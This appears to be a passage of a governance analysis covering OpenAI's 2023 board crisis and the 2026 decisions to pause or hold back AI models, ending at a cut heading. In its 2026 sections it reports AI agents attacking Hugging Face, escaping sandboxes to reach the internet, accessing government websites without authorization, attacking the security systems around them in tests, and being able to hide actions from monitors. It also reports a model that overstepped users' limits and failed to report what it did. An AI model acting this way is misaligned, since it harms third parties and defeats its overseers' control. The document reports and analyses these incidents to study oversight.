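Nothing in this testimony suggests that either model was dangerous, and the review they supposedly missed was not very rigorous. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's trial coverage in The Verge. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, Musk's paid expert witness, said a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. That seems right, because whoever skips the review doesn't yet know whether the model is safe. But Schizer was relying on facts that Musk's lawyers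 had asked him to assume.

### How four directors came to agree

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, including Zilis. The other six were Altman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So the board had the right to dismiss Altman throughout that year, but whether it could do so in practice depended on which directors happened to resign.

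Sutskever put his complaints into a 52-page memo at the request of either D'Angelo alone or D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to the three directors in a self-deleting email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

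Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. Sutskever fully believed her and checked little of what she told him. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the other directors. Looking back, he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

McCauley's reasons overlapped with his. She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders, and said the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them.

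The majority was also fragile. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her position with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later he voted with her against Altman. If Toner had been removed before that vote, the remaining directors would probably have split three to two, for or against Altman depending on Sutskever's vote.

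### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, recounts that Altman asked how he could help. In its public statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

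Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker article discussed in *OpenAI #16* by Mowshowitz (thezvi). Altman has said he meant to accept the dismissal until others fought it, but he told the magazine that his phone records show he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been "an evil coup".

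Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission. That is defensible as a statement of a nonprofit director's duty, but it was a very poor thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the business.

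She was under pressure too. A company lawyer tried what she called an intimidation tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

That weekend, the four part-time directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. The merger would have put two of the leading AI laboratories under Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever did not know which side proposed it. He remembered a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger and thought Toner was the most supportive of the other directors.

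*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* describes Murati as privately supporting the board's original decision while talking with Altman about his possible return. Fortune (2026) reported that when he asked her whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she wrote back, "Sam this is very bad". Late on Sunday, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch.

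Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there, along with any colleagues who joined them.

On Monday, 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, according to reports at the time, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and Microsoft's chief technology officer soon said publicly that it would match their pay. Murati signed first, according to Hao's book. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired three days earlier, also signed.

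On Tuesday, 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back. He and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year.

| Director | Before the dismissal | After the settlement | March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | On the board | Off | On |
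| Greg Brockman | Chair | Off | Off |
| Adam D'Angelo | On; voted to dismiss | On | On |
| Ilya Sutskever | On; voted to dismiss | Off | Off |
| Helen Toner | On; voted to dismiss | Off | Off |
| Tasha McCauley | On; voted to dismiss | Off | Off |
| Bret Taylor and Larry Summers | Off | On, with Taylor as chair | On |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo | Off | Off | On |

After Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained. Even when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three had a majority and could have kept Shear in charge of whatever was left of the company. They still had that formal authority on Tuesday night, and they used it to replace most of the board.

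### The WilmerHale review, and accounts that do not match

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss Altman and that their public statement described their reasons accurately. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving him a chance to answer.

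The findings criticize both sides less than either might have feared. Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Toner and McCauley, still unhappy with the outcome, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it reached its conclusion or shared the report even with its own staff, The Decoder reported. Their complaint has merit, because the people who received the full findings had already reinstated Altman when they commissioned the review. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but he could not judge the investigation.

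The summary's most important claim is that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This appears to contradict the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, but a director could believe the model was harmless and still object to a chief executive misreporting legal advice about reviewing it. WilmerHale may have classified that objection as a matter of trust, though McCauley might have called it a safety concern.

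| Question | Conflicting accounts | Possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the board vote? | 16 November in *Mira Murati's deposition*; OpenAI dates the removal to 17 November | The directors agreed a day before they told Altman |
| How large was Sutskever's file? | 52 pages in his testimony; about 70 pages of messages in the New Yorker | The higher figure may include material on Brockman |
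| How many staff signed? | About 700 in early reports; more than 750 in *Mira Murati's deposition* | People kept signing after the first counts |
| Did Altman deceive the board? | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever said he was dishonest; Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" | None that settles it |

Accounts of Sutskever's preparations also differ. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had thought about removing Altman for that long and assembled the screenshots when the other directors asked. Perhaps he had saved material without a definite plan.

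Altman denied trying to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He was defending his reputation and his job, but the witnesses against him had interests too. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats. Sutskever now runs a rival company, but he testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to CTech, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This makes his evidence against Altman more convincing, because he had a lot to lose by hurting the company.

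### Why the board gave way

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman owned no OpenAI shares directly, but his return would protect the value of everyone else's shares.

More people signed the letter than would have left. Employees risked little by signing, since nobody would have to leave if the threat worked, and a missing name was easy to notice. But the threat could work even if some signers were bluffing. If only one in three of the 700 had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 230 people, or 30% of its staff. Each new signature also made staying look worse, because anyone who stayed might end up with worthless shares in a company that could no longer train a model. Even people who did not much care who ran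 OpenAI had reason to sign once they expected their colleagues to sign.

Loyalty to Altman must have mattered to many who signed the letter, but the letter doesn't measure it. Murati and Sutskever had supplied the case against him and signed anyway. Murati said she was worried about the company "completely blowing up". Sutskever testified that he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed". He denied worrying about his own shares.

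Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave practical. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could carry on with much the same work there. Otherwise, they would have had to find another employer or raise money for a start-up with no models or chips. Altman testified that he considered moving to Microsoft and not returning, according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk, defends for-profit push*. The offer put pressure on the board, though it is hard to say whether Microsoft really wanted 700 new employees or mainly wanted Altman reinstated.

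The directors made this easier by preparing badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Despite eight years at the company, he misjudged the staff, expecting them not to feel strongly either way. Because the board gave no examples of dishonesty, employees had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

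Murati's behaviour suggests that the board would not have won just by publishing its evidence. She knew more about the complaints than almost anybody, and she still preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse. Better communication might have kept some of the staff neutral, especially on the first day, before anyone had organised them. By Monday, an employee could have believed everything in Sutskever's memo and still signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

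Altman's control over information also caused some of the poor preparation. The directors could not question his executives without risking that he would hear about it, and Sutskever expected him to talk his way out. So they worked in secret, relied on one main source, and told nobody whose support they would need. The need for secrecy excuses their narrow inquiry more than their silence afterwards. They could have written a fuller statement without consulting Altman, and after Friday they no longer had a secret to keep from him.

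The staff's threat to leave, which Microsoft made credible, probably decided the outcome. The board's silence helped the staff unite, and the pending share sale gave them a reason to hurry. The evidence cannot show whether loyalty or money motivated the hundreds of employees who never testified, because Altman's return served both.

### What the case proves about power

Robert Dahl's conditions require a defined group that regularly prevails over opponents. Only the existence of opposition is beyond doubt here, since the directors wanted Altman out and he and his supporters wanted him back.

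The group is hard to define because Altman did not win alone. His side came to include Microsoft, hundreds of employees, and Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped to dismiss him. Dahl would have asked whether this coalition existed before Altman's dismissal on Friday and whether it would form again over a different question. There is little sign that it existed before then, since Sutskever and Murati were working against Altman at the time.

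One dispute is also not enough to establish a pattern. Even in those few weeks, Altman did not win every contest, since the talk of removing Toner had come to nothing by the time she voted against him. He also made concessions in the settlement, staying off the board for almost four months and accepting that D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, would remain on it.

Dahl measures power by how much an action changes the probability of an outcome. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would almost certainly have been chief executive at the end of November. They dismissed him, and he was back in the job by then. This rough comparison suggests that the board's legal right to dismiss him gave it almost no power over the outcome that week. But a single result cannot establish a probability, and the board might have kept him out if it had prepared its evidence, chosen a successor who had agreed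 to stay and promised to protect the share sale.

The larger limit on what this episode shows about release decisions is that the board was trying to remove the chief executive, not stop a model. Dismissing him threatened every employee's work and savings. If the directors had instead asked to delay GPT-4 Turbo by six weeks for a review, 700 people probably would not have threatened to resign. The board might therefore have had considerable power over individual releases that it never tried to use, partly because it heard about them late.

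The force of a board's request for a delay depends on what the board can do if the chief executive refuses. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it on Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A later board may therefore hesitate to threaten dismissal, and a chief executive may be less afraid of the threat. OpenAI has also changed its bylaws to make dismissal harder.

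### What the participants say now

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the court that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. She left when OpenAI broke up her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. The breakup came a year after the dismissal, so it is weak evidence that the change of directors caused the breakup.

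According to Quartz (2026), Altman still describes the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" and told the jury that the board gave him little explanation. Sutskever sounded more resigned in his deposition. He expected whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence to be very good at handling power, so choosing among candidates will be like choosing among politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

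In November 2026, an interviewer asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. She said "of course", and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman can be trusted, she said her position was clear, but that people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and more points of view in the decisions.

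## Who held models back in 2026, and on what authority

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 never asked him to hold back a model, as far as outsiders know, but a committee of their successors has. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI also paused training, slowed the development of one model and shelved another, and Anthropic and Meta held back models of their own. It is usually easy to find out who announced such a decision, but much harder to find out who made it and under which rule.

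### What Kolter said under oath

In November 2025, the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter whether his Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He wouldn't say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript, also quotes him as saying that the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before a final review, and that this had delayed the model too.

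The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee can delay a launch by asking for more test results, which staff then have to produce, without voting or accusing anyone of carelessness. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some models go through a set review before release, which may be part of the "current practice" that California's memorandum mentions but doesn't describe.

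Kolter did not name the models, and nobody has published the length of the delays or the reasons for them. He has chaired the committee since September 2024, so if he meant his own time in charge, the two requests could date from any point in the following twenty months, and either or both may have come before 2026. Both predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which matters in judging why OpenAI later stopped other work.

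### Who knew about the agents before July

The attack on Hugging Face followed at least two decisions to continue testing. The advice on 27 June was that a suspicious test could go on, and testing resumed on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed a server. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

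Incident responders and research staff seem to have made these decisions, which were release decisions in the broad sense even though no launch was at issue. There is no public sign that anyone asked the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or Kolter's committee. If nobody did, this was a non-decision, probably an innocent one, at every level with formal authority over dangerous models.

The committee's oversight of the investigation, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, is some evidence that the committee was aware of the problem by then, but it doesn't show whether the committee asked for anything to stop.

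The outside investigation could not fill much of this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the advice of 27 June and the crash of 4 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The preceding ten days would have been more useful for understanding how the company was governed, because people could have stopped the tests then and chose not to.

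### The first pauses

After discovering what its agents had done, OpenAI stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon resumed a limited form of this work, then reviewed the rest case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

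OpenAI says "we" decided all of this. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained the company's thinking to reporters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes him as wanting to be "extremely confident" that OpenAI understands what its models can do. As chief scientist, he could well have ordered the pause himself, but he could also have been the person best able to explain a decision made by Altman or Greg Brockman. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a vote by either board.

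In the same announcement, OpenAI described a change that may affect more decisions than the pause did. Its monitoring software now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Of all the changes in 2026, the new procedure is the clearest transfer of real authority to staff. Work now stops unless somebody shows that continuing is safe, whereas on 27 June the tests continued because nobody had shown that stopping was necessary. Fairly junior employees can stop the work without persuading a chief executive. They may still hesitate, since "expected to" is weaker than "must" and a false alarm can waste a lot of expensive computing. They also have no say over dangers that the software fails to detect.

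### Astra, from suspicion to release

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, is the case with the clearest written rule behind it. On the night of 6 August, after several days of test results and expert advice, the company concluded that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The next day it invoked its Preparedness Framework and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

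A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

Some critics thought the rule should have applied sooner. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in July that on "a plain reading" the models that attacked Hugging Face had met this standard. OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked whether they had, according to Fortune's *AI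 safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol and its other earlier models reached only the High level.

The dispute depends partly on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and how many such systems count as "many", and reasonable people could disagree about both. But OpenAI classifies its own models, so it decides when its strictest rule applies, and in July it had an obvious reason not to announce that it had already reached the threshold for that rule.

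By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, that the safeguards were now sufficient, and that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning. It is impossible to work out how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date.

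OpenAI supported the release with its own tests. In one, it gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that, in a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These are large improvements if the tests resemble what users will try. Whoever approved the launch presumably saw figures like these, which the model's builders had largely produced.

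OpenAI restricted access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions at launch. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by defenders who joined an OpenAI access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a model that refuses such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI acknowledged, that public agencies and businesses would lose some help in fixing their own security weaknesses just as attacks using AI were increasing. A director who cares only about humanity's interests could therefore reasonably support or oppose the restriction.

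Altman or his designee had formal authority over the launch, but none of the three statements about Astra from August and early September names the person who accepted the remaining risk or mentions the committee.

### Eleven days in September

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI could decide whether it had met that condition.

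Reports differ on when OpenAI paused training. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, places the pause after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, several days before the disclosure, which came late the following week. The Associated Press probably dated the pause from when OpenAI announced it. If so, OpenAI stopped training before this particular incident became public.

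During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It told the public on 23 October, more than three weeks after restarting.

The day before, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

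The decision to restart arguably shows who holds power better than the decision to pause. Right after an incident, few people will argue for carrying on. Two weeks later, researchers are waiting and a launch is slipping, and somebody has to decide whether the repairs are good enough. In September OpenAI judged its own repairs, and no outsider is known to have had the right to rule them inadequate. Kolter's committee might have had that right if "safety and security" in its contract covers training, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee used it.

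### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within users' limits and telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to get around restrictions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at avoiding laziness.

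This is in some ways the most encouraging case. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The model was not yet public, so it had not hurt any customers and outsiders could not have tested it widely. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. It must have been embarrassing to say within weeks that the next version was worse on some of the same traits, and that OpenAI did so suggests that testers could report bad news to somebody who would act on it.

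The GPT-6.1 Astra case also has the least visible rule. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" without citing a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and a tendency to overstep instructions is not one of the three dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks. The decision may therefore have been an ordinary product judgement, which executives could reverse just as freely. By Kolter's account, the subject was within his committee's interests. He told the Associated Press in 2025 that it looked at "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, including chatbots that might harm people's mental health. Nobody has said whether the committee discussed GPT-6.1 Astra.

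Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, said that OpenAI was scrapping the release. The difference matters for measuring restraint, because software companies routinely postpone launches to fix faults, whereas abandoning a finished model means writing off most of what it cost to train. Either choice was easier for OpenAI than it would have been in August, since customers already had the first Astra.

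### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, in June 2026. Dianne Penn, head of product management for research and labs, told Axios at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide the conditions for such a release, but Penn did not say in that remark who decided them.

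Other cases at Anthropic and Meta are the limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's halt to some evaluations and training, and Meta's delay of its Muse model. Attributing any of these to a board, an executive or an outside authority would be guesswork, so they do not belong in a count of who decided. At Meta, knowing who decided would tell us less anyway, because Mark Zuckerberg elects the board and it could hardly hold back a model against his wishes.

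### The employees' letter

Staff also argued for restraint in public. AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. By 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was describing the companies themselves as having "joined forces" to sign it. Axios also noted that the companies had all settled on the word "pacing", which it considered rather anodyne. OpenAI had used the word in the title of its announcement the day before.

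Within weeks, companies had adopted the language of their employees' letter. That is a kind of influence, although executives may have liked its wording because it doesn't commit anyone to stopping. Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping".

Crediting the letter with the pauses would require some reason to think executives would not have paused without it. The attack on Hugging Face, which became public the same month, is enough to explain OpenAI's first pause. The effect of the November 2023 staff letter is easier to judge, because the signatories threatened to leave, had somewhere to go, and got the chief executive they wanted within two days.

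Employees probably had more effect through their jobs. Researchers' objections preceded the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In early August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its training pause, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

### Counting the decisions

| What somebody held back | For how long | Who spoke for the decision | Who is on record as deciding | Rule or standard given |
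| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two unnamed OpenAI models | Unknown | Kolter, under oath | Safety and Security Committee, which requested both delays | The committee's authority to request delays |
| OpenAI's internal use of frontier models with code or internet tools | From July, eased case by case | OpenAI | Nobody named | Stricter research security |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI; Pachocki | Nobody named | Stricter monitoring and security |
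| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | Nobody named | More evidence of alignment |
| Parts of Astra's development and its release | Between 7 August and 3 September | OpenAI | Nobody named | Preparedness Framework |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions | From launch, with wider access for defenders planned | OpenAI | Nobody named | Preparedness Framework |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Nobody named | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
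| GPT-6.1 Astra | From September; no later release established | Jain | Nobody named | An unpublished "bar" |
| The less restricted version of Anthropic's Mythos | From June | Penn | Nobody named | None given |

There are ten decisions if Kolter's two requests are counted separately. Two are attributed to a committee and none to a named executive or a full board. The other eight are not attributed to any particular person or body.

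One could instead assign each decision to whoever had formal authority over it. The two Astra decisions would then go to the chief executive or his designee, and Mythos to Anthropic's two responsible executives. That would leave two decisions with a committee, three with executives and five with nobody. The training pauses remain unassigned because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model without specifying who orders work to stop. GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to place, because the chief executive formally approves releases but has nothing to approve if the head of safety systems never recommends one.

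The totals also depend on how you count the informal delays, which Kolter said were many. If there were six, the committee would have caused as many delays as all the unattributed decisions together.

### The delays that nobody hears about

This count includes only disclosed cases, and committees and executives disclose them for different reasons. Kolter's committee meets in confidence, and we know about its two requests only because Musk sued. But a company that pauses training has thousands of employees who may talk about it, and it may want credit for its caution.

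The effect on the totals can be large. Suppose a committee caused *C* delays and executives caused *E*, and the public learns of a fraction *c* of the committee's delays and *e* of the executives'. The committee's share of the visible delays is then *cC* / (*cC* + *eE*). The numbers below are invented, but each row produces two visible committee delays and eight others, as in the count above.

| Invented case | Committee delays, and fraction disclosed | Executive delays, and fraction disclosed | Visible | Committee's true share |
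| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee works in secret | 20, one in ten | 10, eight in ten | 2 and 8 | 67% |
| Both equally open | 4, half | 16, half | 2 and 8 | 20% |

The public record is consistent with the committee doing most of the restraining or little of it. OpenAI's August and September announcements don't mention the committee, but that is only weak evidence that it did nothing, because OpenAI did not announce the two earlier requests either.

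Releases that nobody questioned are also missing, and they are needed to judge how often the checks fail. A committee that stopped two models would look strict if it had reviewed five, but might not if it had reviewed fifty. Outsiders occasionally object after a launch. A watchdog claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 broke California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputed this, and there is no public account of anyone inside the company trying to hold that model back.

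Choices made during training are even harder to see. Not For Private Gain repeats a press report that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is true, somebody accepted that trade-off. It would be one of the more important safety decisions of the year, but it would not appear in any list of delays because the work went ahead.

### Did the checks work, or did exposure?

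It is easy to describe OpenAI's decisions in 2026 favourably. Its tests detected Astra's abilities before launch, and it applied its own written rule and released the model with stronger safeguards. In September it stopped training after a limited breach and held back a successor that its researchers distrusted. It did all this without a court order. Jackson, who dislikes leaving such choices to companies, thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" for GPT-6.1 Astra.

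The unfavourable account starts from the order of events. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May, and employees who saw signs of it in June let the work continue. The company halted this kind of work only after another firm said publicly that it had been attacked. Journalists, politicians and OpenAI's own future stockholders were watching everything it did afterwards. News of GPT-6.1 Astra broke the day before executives were due to meet President Trump about AI.

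The strongest version of this account, that OpenAI restrained itself *only* after exposure, is wrong. Kolter described his committee's two requests in May, two months before the attack became public, and he had earlier refused to take credit for anything similar. If OpenAI had wanted delays only for show, it would not have kept them secret.

But those requests concerned releases. The evidence that exposure mattered is much better for training and for use inside the company. The closest thing to an experiment is the contrast between 27 June and 20 September. In June, a warning that agents were doing something suspicious led to advice to carry on. In September, training of the most capable models stopped for 11 days because a model had limited access to the internet. Two events are too few to calculate Robert Dahl's probabilities, especially as the September breach may have been easier to recognise.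 Still, a warning seems to have become much more likely to lead to a pause, and the attack was publicly disclosed between the two dates.

OpenAI also introduced the new monitoring in between, and might have stopped in September simply because its software and staff now caught such things quickly. But it introduced those measures in response to the attack, so exposure would deserve part of the credit even then. How long the effect will last is less clear, because the monitoring takes a good deal of computing power and an executive looking for savings after a quiet year might cut it.

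Jackson's objection would apply even if the checks had worked perfectly. He thought OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right but worried that it was "seemingly unilateral", because he doesn't think a private company should decide whether the public is exposed to a potentially dangerous product. A company with the authority to hold back a model in September could also decide to release it in October.

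## What governments and courts can override

In the United States, a company does not ordinarily need a licence to release a frontier model, so officials who want to change a release decision need another way to do it. Some have legal power, meaning they can issue an order, or ask a judge to issue one, that the company must obey by law. Others can only apply pressure, by making refusal expensive or embarrassing. An attorney general who opens an investigation has not ordered the company to do anything, but executives may hold a model back to avoid having to explain its release to her later.

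### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court to enforce the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure. These terms leave the power to halt a release with the OpenAI Foundation, so the officials cannot stop a model themselves. They would have to prove that OpenAI had broken a term, for example that its directors had weighed investors' returns in a safety decision, which is hard to do from outside. Not For Private Gain notes two requirements that could help them find out: OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, though nothing about those meetings is public, and the nonprofit must pay for any experts an attorney general hires.

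On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. Bonta says OpenAI told his investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, though a court might count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. The order matters more than the fine because it could let a judge set the conditions for testing unreleased models, which OpenAI's staff decided for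 themselves in June and July.

The case has only begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. Bonta's investigation may already have been useful, though, because he says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

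At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. Florida's attorney general also sued Altman personally, as his office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These suits come after a release, so they can affect the next release mainly by making executives more careful.

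### Fines for breaking one's own rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

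SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore mainly punishes companies for departing from what they have published. A company that openly accepted a high level of risk in its framework could probably release a risky model without breaking this part of the law.

New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

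### The European Commission

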